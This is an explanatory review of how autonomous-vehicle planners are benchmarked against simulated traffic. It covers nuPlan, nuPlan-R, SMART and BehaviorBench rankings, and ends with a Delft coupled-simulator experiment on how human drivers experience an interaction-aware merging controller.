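The learned traffic is closer to the recordings than IDM traffic on every measure. But if the measures include the cars on log replay, those cars match the recordings automatically. The measures also don't test whether a particular car responds as a person would when the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not. For example, traffic can have a realistic overall spread of TTC values even if cars respond wrongly to a merge.

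The ranking of planners changed when learned cars replaced IDM cars. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two sets of scenes that Peng and colleagues used. Test14-Random is a random selection from 14 scene types, and Test14-Hard is more difficult. On Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 among IDM cars to 67.33 among learned cars, while Diffusion-Planner's rose from 68.83 to 75.70.

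Peng and colleagues also counted the scenes in which a planner did reasonably well on every core measure. Diffusion-Planner did so in 65% of the Test14-Hard scenes and PDM-Closed in 47%. They conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple behaviour of IDM cars, and that nuPlan-R is a fairer test of interaction.

Part of PDM-Closed's disadvantage comes from the choice of scenes. To create Test14-Hard, Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 in which it did worst, which gives every other planner an advantage. This selection cannot explain why PDM-Closed did worse when the traffic changed, since the scenes stayed the same, but it makes the final ranking a poor guide to which planner is better overall.

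### What the replayed human's score shows

Researchers often include the recorded human driver in the comparison by making the ego vehicle follow the recorded path. On Test14-Random, this replayed human scored 75.86 and PDM-Closed scored 91.64 when IDM controlled the other cars. When a learned model controlled them, the replayed human scored 94.25 and PDM-Closed scored 90.62. These scores alone do not establish that IDM traffic penalises good human driving or that learned traffic rewards it.

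A replayed human driver cannot react to the simulated traffic. Suppose the car ahead in the recording pulled away from a traffic light at 2 m/s², and the human driver followed 5 m behind. In the simulation, the IDM car that replaces the lead car accelerates at only 1 m/s². After four seconds it has travelled 8 m instead of 16 m, and the replayed human has hit it from behind. A real driver would have waited. The collision counts as the ego vehicle's fault, so the score for the scene is zero.

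Cheng and colleagues' results support this explanation. The controller sometimes drifts off the recorded path, which could also lower the score. To rule this out, they tested a replay that followed the human's path perfectly. It scored 96.63 with log replay but 77.38 among IDM cars, so nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between the human's fixed path and the IDM cars' new ones. The low score is a poor measure of how well a person would drive in that traffic.

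The high score among learned cars needs a similar check. If the ego vehicle does exactly what the recorded driver did, a perfect model of the surrounding drivers should roughly reproduce the recorded traffic, and the replayed human should do well. But log replay would also pass this test, even though its cars don't react to the ego vehicle. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion-Planner, gives most of the log-replay scores needed for a comparison, and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) gives the remaining one, for Diffusion-Planner on Test14-Hard. PlanTF, in the table below, is Cheng and colleagues' own learned planner.

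| Planner | Random: IDM cars | Random: nuPlan-R | Random: log replay | Hard: IDM cars | Hard: nuPlan-R | Hard: log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 75.86 | 94.25 | 94.03 | 68.80 | 85.85 | 85.96 |
| IDM planner | 72.42 | 70.75 | 70.39 | 62.26 | 57.49 | 56.15 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 90.05 | 75.19 | 67.33 | 65.08 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 85.62 | 60.34 | 73.41 | 69.70 |
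| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 89.19 | 68.83 | 75.70 | 75.99 |

The nuPlan-R scores are almost the same as the log-replay scores. Nine of the ten pairs differ by less than 2.3 points, and the exception, PlanTF on Test14-Hard, differs by 3.7. Published scores for the same planner in the same traffic can vary by a point or two between papers, so most of these differences mean little.

Diffusion-Planner already led PDM-Closed on Test14-Hard with log replay, by 75.99 to 65.08. Removing the IDM cars was so enough to change the ranking, and making some of the cars react had little further effect. The reacting cars may stay close to their recorded paths, or there may be too few of them to affect many scenes. The diffusion model also takes a goal for each car as input, and if those goals come from the recording, they would pull the cars back towards where they originally went.

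Traffic that stays close to the recordings could favour planners trained on similar recordings. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers do reasonably well with log replay, which is what they saw in training, but have difficulty adapting to IDM cars. Their higher scores in nuPlan-R may therefore reflect familiar traffic as much as skill at dealing with other drivers.

### A different result with another learned model

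Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with a different learned model, SMART, and got nearly the opposite result. SMART predicts each car's next half-second of movement from the recent past, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The replayed human driver's score fell from 80 to 76 on Val14 and from 69 to 64 on Test14-Hard when SMART instead of IDM controlled the other cars. Diffusion-Planner's score fell from 83 to 78 on Val14 and from 68 to 63 on Test14-Hard. PDM-Closed's score fell from 93 to 89 and from 76 to 74, but remained higher than Diffusion-Planner's on both sets.

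Hagedorn and colleagues trained SMART on nuPlan recordings, so training on the same data does not in itself give learned planners an advantage. When SMART replaced the IDM on Val14, planners that imitate human drivers lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2. On Test14-Hard, the imitators lost 2.8 points and the rule-based planners lost 4.5. The results probably differ from nuPlan-R's because SMART drives the surrounding vehicles in general, whereas nuPlan-R leaves all but a selected few on log replay. SMART traffic therefore has more opportunity to depart from the recording.

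SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and in scenes that involve several lanes, such as lane changes and turns, many planners' scores fell less than elsewhere or rose. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic overstates planners' overall performance but understates their ability to interact with other vehicles. The clearest example is the IDM planner, whose score rose by up to 12% when SMART drove the other cars. When IDM drives them, neither the planner nor the traffic responds to vehicles alongside, so cars appear suddenly in front of each other.

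The best planner in this comparison was CaRL, which learned by trial and error in nuPlan's simulator instead of copying human drivers. Among SMART cars, it scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on Test14-Hard. But it had trained among IDM cars, and on interPlan's lane-change scenes in dense traffic, its score fell from 66 among IDM cars to 29 among SMART cars. In light traffic, its score rose slightly, from 63 to 69. Each traffic level had only ten scenes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 37-point fall suggests that CaRL had learned to rely on how IDM cars behave.

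PDM-Closed scored 61 or 62 on the same scenes among IDM cars, whether traffic was light, medium or dense. It cannot change lanes, so this is probably the score for staying in lane when the route requires a lane change. Smooth, collision-free driving raises the score, and missing the merge lowers it relatively little.

Researchers still regularly use IDM traffic. In October 2026, *ExecDiffuser* reported its main nuPlan results with log replay and IDM cars, and treated the IDM results as evidence about interaction. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses log replay, IDM and SMART, which makes it easier to see whether a planner's success depends on one kind of traffic.

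Two other common benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, test end-to-end systems. Peng and colleagues' comparison lists the original 2024 version of each as having traffic that does not react. NAVSIM now has a second version, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results on both versions in *INTERACT*. A variant of Bench2Drive, Bench2Drive-R, adds cars that react, but the IDM drives them.

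## BehaviorBench: one planner against many kinds of traffic

Rankings on nuPlan changed when researchers replaced the surrounding cars, but each of those studies tried only two or three kinds of traffic. BehaviorBench, a benchmark from May 2026, tests every planner in eight kinds of traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. It runs in PufferDrive, a simulator they report is roughly 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan's.

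### Finding scenes that need interaction

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second recordings from American cities. Each test starts with the road users in their recorded positions, and the planner must drive the ego vehicle to a goal taken from the recording.

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the researchers gave each scene an interactivity score:

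$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

Each $c_i$ is one of the counts in the table, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value at which it receives full marks.

| Count | Weight | Full marks at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time with TTC under 3 s | 0.20 | 6 s |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration, counted more heavily near others | 0.15 | 60 |
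| Changes in its steering, counted more heavily near others | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

Suppose two paths cross the ego vehicle's path, TTC is under 3 s for three seconds, ten road users are nearby and the goal is 50 m away. If the acceleration and steering counts are each half their limit, the sum is 0.55.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise. A multiplier of 0.5 would cut this scene's score to 0.275. The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes form the interactive set. Another 1,000, drawn at random, test the same planners in ordinary driving.

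PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of the nuPlan competition, cannot change lanes, so the multiplier puts it at a disadvantage. The counts also measure how busy and close the traffic was, and don't establish that two drivers adapted to each other.

### How the score works

$$\text{score} = G\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{heading}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

$G$ is 1 if the ego vehicle reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision, and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{comfort}}$ falls each time acceleration or jerk exceeds a limit. $S_{\text{heading}}$ is the share of time the vehicle points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction. $S_{\text{centre}}$ falls from 1 to 0 as the vehicle's average distance from the centre line grows to 2 m.

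A vehicle that reaches its goal safely and comfortably, points the right way 90% of the time and averages 0.4 m from the centre line scores 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.89. A vehicle that stops short of the goal scores zero, however well it drove. Researchers average the scores over all scenes and multiply by 100.

Like nuPlan's score, BehaviorBench's has no term for courtesy. Near misses don't affect the score either, because TTC is used only to choose scenes. The rules on fault are stricter than nuPlan's in that the ego vehicle is at fault if it is changing lanes when another car hits it from behind.

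### Eight kinds of traffic

Two of the eight settings are IDM cars and log replay. A third is SMART, the learned model that Hagedorn and colleagues tried on nuPlan. SMART (Wu, Gao and Feng, 2024) chooses each movement from a fixed set of short movements, and BehaviorBench uses a version trained on the Waymo recordings.

The other five settings use cars that learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. In self-play, copies of the same software control all the cars, so the traffic around each car becomes more skilful as that car improves. The method needs no recordings of human driving.

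Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where winning is the only aim. Driving also depends on shared conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that cars trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This can work well when all the cars are copies of each other.

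Distelzweig and colleagues trained one self-play driver with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used it both as a planner under test and as a kind of traffic. It trained for 10¹¹ steps of 0.1 seconds each, or more than 300 years of driving, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

The remaining four settings use reward conditioning. The software receives the weights of its reward as an extra input, and each car gets a new random set of these weights at the start of every training episode. A single network therefore learns many driving styles, and a tester can select one by fixing the reward weights.

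| Weight or limit | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed at which reaching the goal counts (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Collision penalty, before an addition for speed | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for uncomfortable driving | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The eighth setting mixes the three styles. None of the styles includes a reward for sparing other drivers discomfort. *SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulated drivers such a reward.

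### The ranking reverses

Among IDM cars, PDM-Closed scored 23.99 on the interactive scenes and the self-play planner scored 46.69. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed scored 63.67 and the self-play planner scored 58.77. In all eight kinds of traffic, the self-play planner did better on the interactive scenes and PDM-Closed did better on the random ones.

PDM-Closed's 23.99 isn't directly comparable with the 92.13 it scored on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, so the 68-point gap doesn't measure the effect of interaction. The simulators, scenes and scoring formulas all differ, and nuPlan doesn't give zero for missing a goal. The planners' rankings can still be compared, and the components of the score show why they changed.

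| With IDM traffic (%) | Interactive: PDM-Closed | Interactive: self-play | Random: PDM-Closed | Random: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 24.8 | 80.2 | 67.7 | 92.2 |
| Caused a collision | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Comfort | 90.6 | 27.9 | 89.3 | 26.5 |
| Heading | 94.6 | 65.8 | 93.0 | 76.4 |
| Lane centre | 96.1 | 65.3 | 92.7 | 64.2 |

PDM-Closed rarely caused a crash, but it did not reach the goal in three-quarters of the interactive scenes. The ego vehicle has to come within 2 m of the goal, so a car that stays in its own lane will usually miss a goal in the next lane.

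The self-play planner also reached its goal more often on the random scenes. PDM-Closed scored higher on them because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane. If the score counted only safe arrival, the self-play planner would lead on both sets, so the reversal depends partly on how much weight the formula gives to driving style.

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a self-play planner on nuPlan's maps and ran it in nuPlan's own simulator. On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92.13 and the self-play planner scored 67.24, but on the harder interPlan scenes they were almost level, at 41.68 and 42.10. The simulator and basic scoring rules were the same in both tests, and PDM-Closed again lost its lead when the scenes became harder.

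The researchers then combined PDM-Closed with the self-play planner. The hybrid normally drives with PDM-Closed's 15 proposals. When all 15 score zero, it simulates the self-play planner's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best. It had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene set, but it scored only 48.49 on the interactive scenes with IDM cars.

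### Good with copies, worse with strangers

The self-play planner's collision rate depended heavily on who else was on the road. The table gives the results for the interactive scenes.

| Traffic | Self-play planner caused a collision (%) | Self-play planner reached goal (%) | PDM-Closed caused a collision (%) | PDM-Closed reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5 | 96.9 | 0.9 | 30.6 |
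| Aggressive | 0.9 | 96.2 | 0.6 | 35.2 |
| Mixed | 3.1 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 25.4 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 88.8 | 0.7 | 30.4 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 80.2 | 1.7 | 24.8 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 81.5 | 1.0 | 31.3 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 76.0 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 63.7 | 3.1 | 21.2 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the planner overfitted to its training partners: it learned habits that work only with them. On a real road, it might push into a gap because the car behind always braked in time in training.

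More training did not fix the problem. The researchers tested versions of the planner saved at different stages of training. Its collision rate with copies of itself stayed close to zero throughout, while its rate with IDM cars stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily decline. The gap was even larger for a second planner, which had a more elaborate reward that covered comfort and lane-keeping.

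Cornelisse and colleagues, two of whom also worked on BehaviorBench, found the reverse in planners they had trained only among replayed human drivers. These planners caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of tests with replayed drivers, but 0.8 to 1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. Each kind of planner did best in the traffic it had trained in, which supports the overfitting explanation.

Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, though. Some of the collisions with replayed cars would not happen with drivers who could brake. BehaviorBench also removes each car when it reaches its goal, so fast drivers such as the copies and the aggressive cars probably disappear sooner and leave an emptier road, while cautious cars stay in the way. That would fit the low collision rates in the first two rows and the high rate among cautious cars. Distelzweig and colleagues do not separate this effect from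 overfitting.

As a possible remedy, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small imitation model on 30 minutes of human driving, then ran self-play with a penalty that grew as the planner's choices departed from the model's. The share of tests in which the planner caused a collision with replayed drivers fell from 2.1% to about 0.7%. The planner also took longer to finish a scene, 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8, and left longer gaps. On the 200 hardest scenes, it still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of tests.

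With replayed drivers, their ordinary self-play planner caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 9.5% for BehaviorBench's. Both teams drew these scenes at random from the same dataset, so the size of the problem seems to depend a good deal on the details of training and the rules for assigning fault.

### Why the cautious driver crashed more

In a separate experiment, the ego vehicle drove among IDM cars in each of the three reward-conditioned styles. As expected, it collided most often in the aggressive style, but it collided slightly more often in the cautious style than in the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself provoke dangerous encounters.

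This is plausible because a car that starts to cross and then stops halfway occupies space that others expected it to clear. The benchmark's measurements of simulated traffic also suggest this, because the pattern of collisions matched the recordings less closely when every car used the cautious style than when every car used the normal one.

But the comparison is weaker evidence about caution than it appears. The "cautious" driver is slower and smoother than the normal one, but the table of weights shows that both have the same collision penalty. The cautious driver's reward also favours driving to one side of the lane, unlike the normal driver's, and its lower speed keeps it among other cars for longer before it reaches its goal. Any of these differences could add collisions even if hesitation played no part.

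The researchers report no error bars. At a collision rate of 4%, a result from 1,000 scenes has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a small difference between two styles could be noise.

### How human are the simulated drivers?

To answer this, Distelzweig and colleagues used the scoring method of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition to build realistic simulated road users. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*.

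A model simulates the next eight seconds of a recorded scene 32 times. The scorer then compares the simulations with the recording on nine measures, in three groups:

- Motion covers speed, acceleration and the corresponding two measures of turning.
- Interaction covers distance to the nearest object, collisions and TTC.
- Use of the road covers distance to the road's edge and leaving the road.

For each measure, the 32 simulations give a spread of values, from which the scorer works out how probable the recorded values were:

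$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right)$$

$x_t$ is the recorded value at time $t$, and $p(x_t)$ is the share of simulated values in the same range. The overall score is a weighted average of the nine results. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road have double weight.

Even the recording scores less than 1. Suppose a car spent half the scene at 10 m/s and half at 12 m/s, and a simulation copied it exactly. The scorer pools the values from all moments, so each speed has a probability of 0.5, and $m$ is 0.5. The recording's score is therefore the practical maximum.

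| Source of movement, interactive scenes | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Use of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Normal | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Aggressive | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mixed | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Cautious | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
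| Self-play planner | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random movement | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

SMART matches the recordings most closely. The three conditioned styles are about as realistic as the IDM overall, so they make the traffic more varied but not more humanlike. Random movement scores 0.41, so the useful part of the scale is narrow, and the gap between SMART and the IDM is larger relative to that range than to the full scale.

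As with nuPlan-R's realism measures, a high score on BehaviorBench's realism test doesn't show that a model reacts properly to an unfamiliar planner. The same model controls every car in the test, including the ego vehicle. Montali and colleagues warn that replayed cars seem far more aggressive than real drivers and that IDM cars are too accommodating. They suggest testing simulated traffic with a separate planner that the traffic model's designers don't control.

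A planner that drives realistically can still be unsafe. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, SMART as the planner caused a collision in 14.3% of tests with IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for the self-play planner. Cornelisse and colleagues found that SMART had the best realism score in their comparison but caused more collisions than their planner trained with human data.

BehaviorBench doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, which determine who goes first in many encounters on real roads. Its pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded movements. No people take part in the tests. Cornelisse and colleagues caution that results with replayed and IDM cars may not carry over to public roads.

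### Other benchmarks for particular encounters

interPlan, the set of edited nuPlan scenes, began with a search for difficult scenes that already existed. According to *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, PDM-Closed scored below 60 on 51 of the Val14 scenes. In 20 of these, the simulation itself was faulty, for instance because the car started off the road. Eight contained unrealistically dangerous IDM cars, and 13 came down to basic errors by the planner. None required the ego vehicle to negotiate a lane change.

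The researchers therefore built 80 scenes by hand, 30 of which require lane changes. They also used two kinds of IDM driver, a conservative one that brakes as soon as the ego vehicle enters its lane and an assertive one that waits until the ego vehicle has fully merged. Real drivers differ in more than when they start to brake, and the researchers say that realistic traffic was not their main aim. In July 2026, *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) added InterPlan-LongTail, another 80 scenes made with interPlan's tools.

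*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces SocioDrive-Bench, which records how other drivers respond. The paper also presents a model that generates video of traffic. The benchmark contains 20,000 clips, 80% from nuPlan and the rest from the simulator CARLA. In each clip, the ego vehicle puts pressure on someone, defends itself against someone else's move, or negotiates with them. An aggressive cut-in, for example, counts as an interaction if a car less than 15 m behind then brakes at more than 1.5 m/s² or its TTC drops suddenly. nuPlan and BehaviorBench leave this imposed braking out of their scores. AI models write the descriptions of each clip.

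Yan and colleagues used the benchmark to measure how often simulated drivers slow down when the ego vehicle forces its way in. With the instruction "Polite", drivers in their video model slowed down 82% of the time, while replayed drivers never did. This shows that the model follows the instruction. However, the comparison includes no human rate, and more yielding counts as better, so the 82% doesn't indicate how often people would yield.

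*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) covers encounters with ambulances, fire engines and police cars. It has seven types of scene, such as an emergency vehicle crossing a red light or passing between two queues. Other drivers follow programmed rules. When the siren is on, they either change lanes to clear the way or pull towards the edge of their lanes and wait; otherwise, they drive normally. A driver with no room to move tries again later, so the rules can produce delays, but they leave out drivers who panic, misjudge where the siren is coming from or ignore it.

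The tests cover software that detects vehicles, predicts their paths or judges danger from video, but not planners. In the prediction test, assuming that every vehicle would keep its present speed and direction gave an average error of 1.44 m over the next five seconds. The best learned model, which had no extra training on these scenes, averaged 1.88 m. The test used only one recorded run of each scene type, all on the same map, so the results may reflect those particular runs as much as the presence of an emergency vehicle.

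## The Delft merging experiment

Simulated traffic can show whether a planner crashes or misses its goal, but not whether people in the other cars would have found its driving confusing or frightening. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, studied this at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They had people merge on a simulated motorway and told them they would meet only each other, though the other car was sometimes automated.

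The automated car used an interaction-aware controller, a type of software that researchers developed for exactly this kind of encounter.

### Predicting how a driver will respond

Many planners, including PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did well on nuPlan, predict where other cars will go and then keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this approach produces defensive driving that other people find hard to interpret, because the planner ignores its own effect on them. For example, when a car starts to edge into a lane, the driver behind often slows down.

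An interaction-aware controller predicts how a human driver would respond to each manoeuvre it could make, then chooses the manoeuvre with the best predicted result. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how Sadigh's team built one.

The controller needs a model of the human driver. The model assumes that drivers roughly maximise a reward, which is a weighted sum:

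$$R_H = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n$$

Each $\phi$ measures one feature of the driving, such as the distance from the lane centre or how close another car is. Each weight $w$ shows how much drivers care about that feature. The team recorded human driving in a simulator and found the weights that best explained it.

The controller then compares its own possible plans. If $u_A$ is a plan for the automated car, $u_H$ is a response by the human driver and $R_A$ is the automated car's own reward, then

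$$u_H^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_A, u_H), \qquad u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(u_A,\, u_H^*(u_A)\big).$$

Here "arg max" means the option with the highest value. The first equation gives the driver's best response to one plan. The second gives the plan that is best for the automated car once the driver has responded. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, with the automated car as leader.

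Suppose an automated car on a slip road can merge ahead of a driver or behind them, and the driver can slow down or hold speed. The rewards might be as follows.

| Automated car's plan | Driver's response | Driver's reward | Automated car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in ahead | Ease off | −2 | 8 |
| Move in ahead | Hold speed | −20 | −50 |
| Drop in behind | Ease off | −3 | 3 |
| Drop in behind | Hold speed | 0 | 5 |

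The controller moves the car in ahead of the driver because that gives the car a higher payoff. If the car moves in ahead, the driver does better by easing off, and the car's payoff is 8. If it drops in behind, the driver does better by holding speed, and the car's payoff is 5.

That choice relies on an accurate driver model. If a share $q$ of drivers would hold their speed anyway, perhaps because they haven't noticed the car, moving in ahead is worth $8 - 58q$ on average. Dropping in behind is worth 5, so it becomes the better plan once $q$ exceeds about 5%.

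In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) deal with some of this uncertainty by letting the car test the driver. For example, the car might inch forward at a junction and use the driver's reaction to estimate their driving style or attentiveness.

The first equation also takes the automated car's plan as given, so the model assumes that the driver knows what the car is about to do. This assumption is more plausible over a very short period, when the car's movement reveals its plan. If the movement is hard to interpret, the driver may respond to a plan that the car does not have.

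### Earlier tests with people

Sadigh and colleagues tested whether their controller could influence real drivers. Ten people drove in a simple simulator that showed the road from above. In one scenario, the researchers rewarded the automated car for slowing the person down. The car merged in front of them, and people drove more slowly than in the comparison runs. In another, the car backed up slightly at a junction, and more people went first.

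These results show that the controller could change what people did, but not whether people understood the car or minded its behaviour. In the first scenario, slowing the other driver down counted as success, though that driver might have felt cut off.

Scarì and colleagues reviewed how researchers had tested later controllers of this type. They found that most evaluations were simulations without human drivers and focused on the automated car's speed, acceleration, safety margins or computing time. When people did take part, the researchers usually wanted to show that the controller could run in real time.

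Two of the lane-changing studies in the review reported only single encounters. Another had 20 participants but described only a few interactions in detail. In the 2018 paper's study of attentive and distracted drivers, eight people drove with the controller, and the main systematic result was whether they yielded. The most thorough test in the review was by Li and colleagues in 2023. They recorded the brain activity of 24 participants and asked them how safe and comfortable they felt, but each person encountered the controller only three times.

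Research on how people react to automated cars has had the opposite problem. According to Scarì and colleagues, simulator studies mostly use cars that follow a fixed program. Participants can report what they think of such a car, but the car doesn't respond when they slow down or keep going.

### Four areas to measure

The Delft team wanted to evaluate both the controller and the experience of the people around it, so they took measures from research on human-robot interaction and grouped them into four domains.

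| Domain | What it covers | Main measures | How researchers can measure them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | How the encounter affects the driver | Trust, perceived safety, physical safety, comfort with the distance | Questionnaires, heart rate, buttons or a joystick, collision counts, distances between vehicles |
| Interaction perception | How the driver interprets the other vehicle | Legibility, sociability | Predictions of its next move, rating scales |
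| Interaction effort | How hard the driver has to work | Workload, situation awareness, smoothness of the other vehicle's motion | Questionnaires, eye tracking, a second task, pauses with questions, analysis of speed and path |
| Interaction ability | How well the automated vehicle handles the encounter | Success, time taken, similarity to human motion, awareness of people | Completed manoeuvres, timing, comparison with human paths |

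Trust is a driver's willingness to rely on the automated vehicle. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, which they can also give before a test to learn each person's existing attitude.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, which can differ from how close they came to a crash. After the drive, researchers might use a questionnaire to ask whether the other vehicle got in the way and whether the person could keep their preferred speed. During the drive, heart rate can reveal stress, and people can use a button or joystick to report changes in feeling as they occur, although using it may distract them.

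Legibility is how easily another driver can tell from a vehicle's motion what it will do next. Researchers can ask participants during a drive to predict the vehicle's next move and rate their confidence, and ask after the drive whether it did what they expected. Asking during the drive gives more precise answers but interrupts normal driving.

Sociability, or how well a vehicle follows social conventions, is difficult to score because conventions vary from place to place. In an example from Scarì and colleagues, drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto a motorway, while drivers elsewhere may not. They found rating scales for the social skills of robots, but no standard questionnaire for encounters between automated cars and human drivers.

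Workload is the mental and physical effort that a task demands. Drivers can rate their own workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire. Researchers can also give them a second task, assuming they will do it less well when driving takes more of their attention. Situation awareness means noticing what is around, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. To test it, researchers can freeze the simulation at a random moment and ask what the driver knows about the scene.

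Researchers often measure how closely an automated car's motion matches a human driver's by averaging the distance between their positions at matching moments. If the automated car makes the same merge at 20 m/s but one second later, it is always 20 m behind, and that is its average error. Another method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses time to line up the two paths before comparing them, and would find almost no difference. Like open-loop tests, both methods penalise a sensible manoeuvre that differs from the human driver's.

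The domains overlap. The framework puts collisions under interaction effect, but the Delft team counted them under interaction ability in their own experiment. Some measures also suit robots with an operator better than automated cars among other drivers. For example, "neglect tolerance" is how well a robot keeps working when its user ignores it, but the other drivers are not users of the automated car.

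The framework sets no pass mark and gives no rule for combining the measures. The researchers say they did not intend it as a checklist. It helps testers decide what to record, but they still have to judge whether a car that is legible but tiring to drive beside is acceptable.

### Why the researchers linked two simulators

In a linked simulator, two people drive separate cars on the same virtual road, and each sees the other's car move, so both can respond as they would on a real road. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) explain in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* that recorded traffic is less suitable for studying these interactions. Recordings do not show how drivers used their pedals and steering wheels, and researchers cannot choose the cars' positions and speeds at the start of an encounter.

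An earlier study, *Interactive Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, showed its 18 participants the road from above. Participants in the 2025 experiment saw it from inside the virtual cars.

Twenty people took part, in ten pairs. Their average age was 25.7, and most were students or researchers at the university who already knew about automated vehicles. Each drove with a steering wheel and pedals while wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. Noise-cancelling headphones kept them from talking to each other.

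The road had one motorway lane and a merging lane. At first, cruise control set the speed and the participants only steered, so that every encounter began in a similar way. Where the merging lane began, a road sign and a sound signalled that both drivers now controlled their speed. The speed limit was 80 km/h, and the researchers asked the drivers to exceed it only in critical circumstances.

After ten practice runs with each other, every participant drove ten times in each of four conditions, in random order:

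- on the motorway, with the other participant joining
- on the motorway, with an automated car joining
- on the slip road, with the other participant on the motorway
- on the slip road, with an automated car on the motorway

The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the automated cars were green and grey. The instructions did not mention the colours, which were meant to help people describe particular cars afterwards.

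During each run, participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt. The headset recorded how long they looked towards the other car, as a measure of workload. The researchers also recorded collisions and who went first, and gave participants a questionnaire at the end. These measures covered all four domains, with one type of measure in each.

### What happened at the merge

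There were 14 collisions. Scarì and colleagues report rates of 1% in both conditions with another person and 3% in both conditions with the automated car, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These rates use 200 runs for each condition, which counts every encounter between two people twice, once in the condition for the driver on the motorway and once in the condition for the partner joining from the slip road. Each of the ten pairs met 20 times, which made 200 separate encounters. In the runs with automated cars, each participant met a different car, which made 400 separate encounters.

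The paper lists three collisions between human drivers and 11 with the automated car. If each of the three was a separate crash, the collision rates are 1.5% and 2.75%. At those rates, the automated car collided a little under twice as often as a human driver. Based on the published percentages, it would be three times as often.

Neither comparison can establish that the car was as safe as a human driver, because there were too few collisions. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the automated car's collision rate to the human rate in this simulator runs from about 0.5 to 10. The researchers would have needed roughly 2,000 encounters of each kind to reliably detect a difference between 1.5% and 2.75%.

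The car on the motorway usually stayed ahead, whether a human or an automated system was driving it. The order of the cars differed significantly between human and automated partners when participants were on the slip road (p = 0.024), but not when they were on the motorway.

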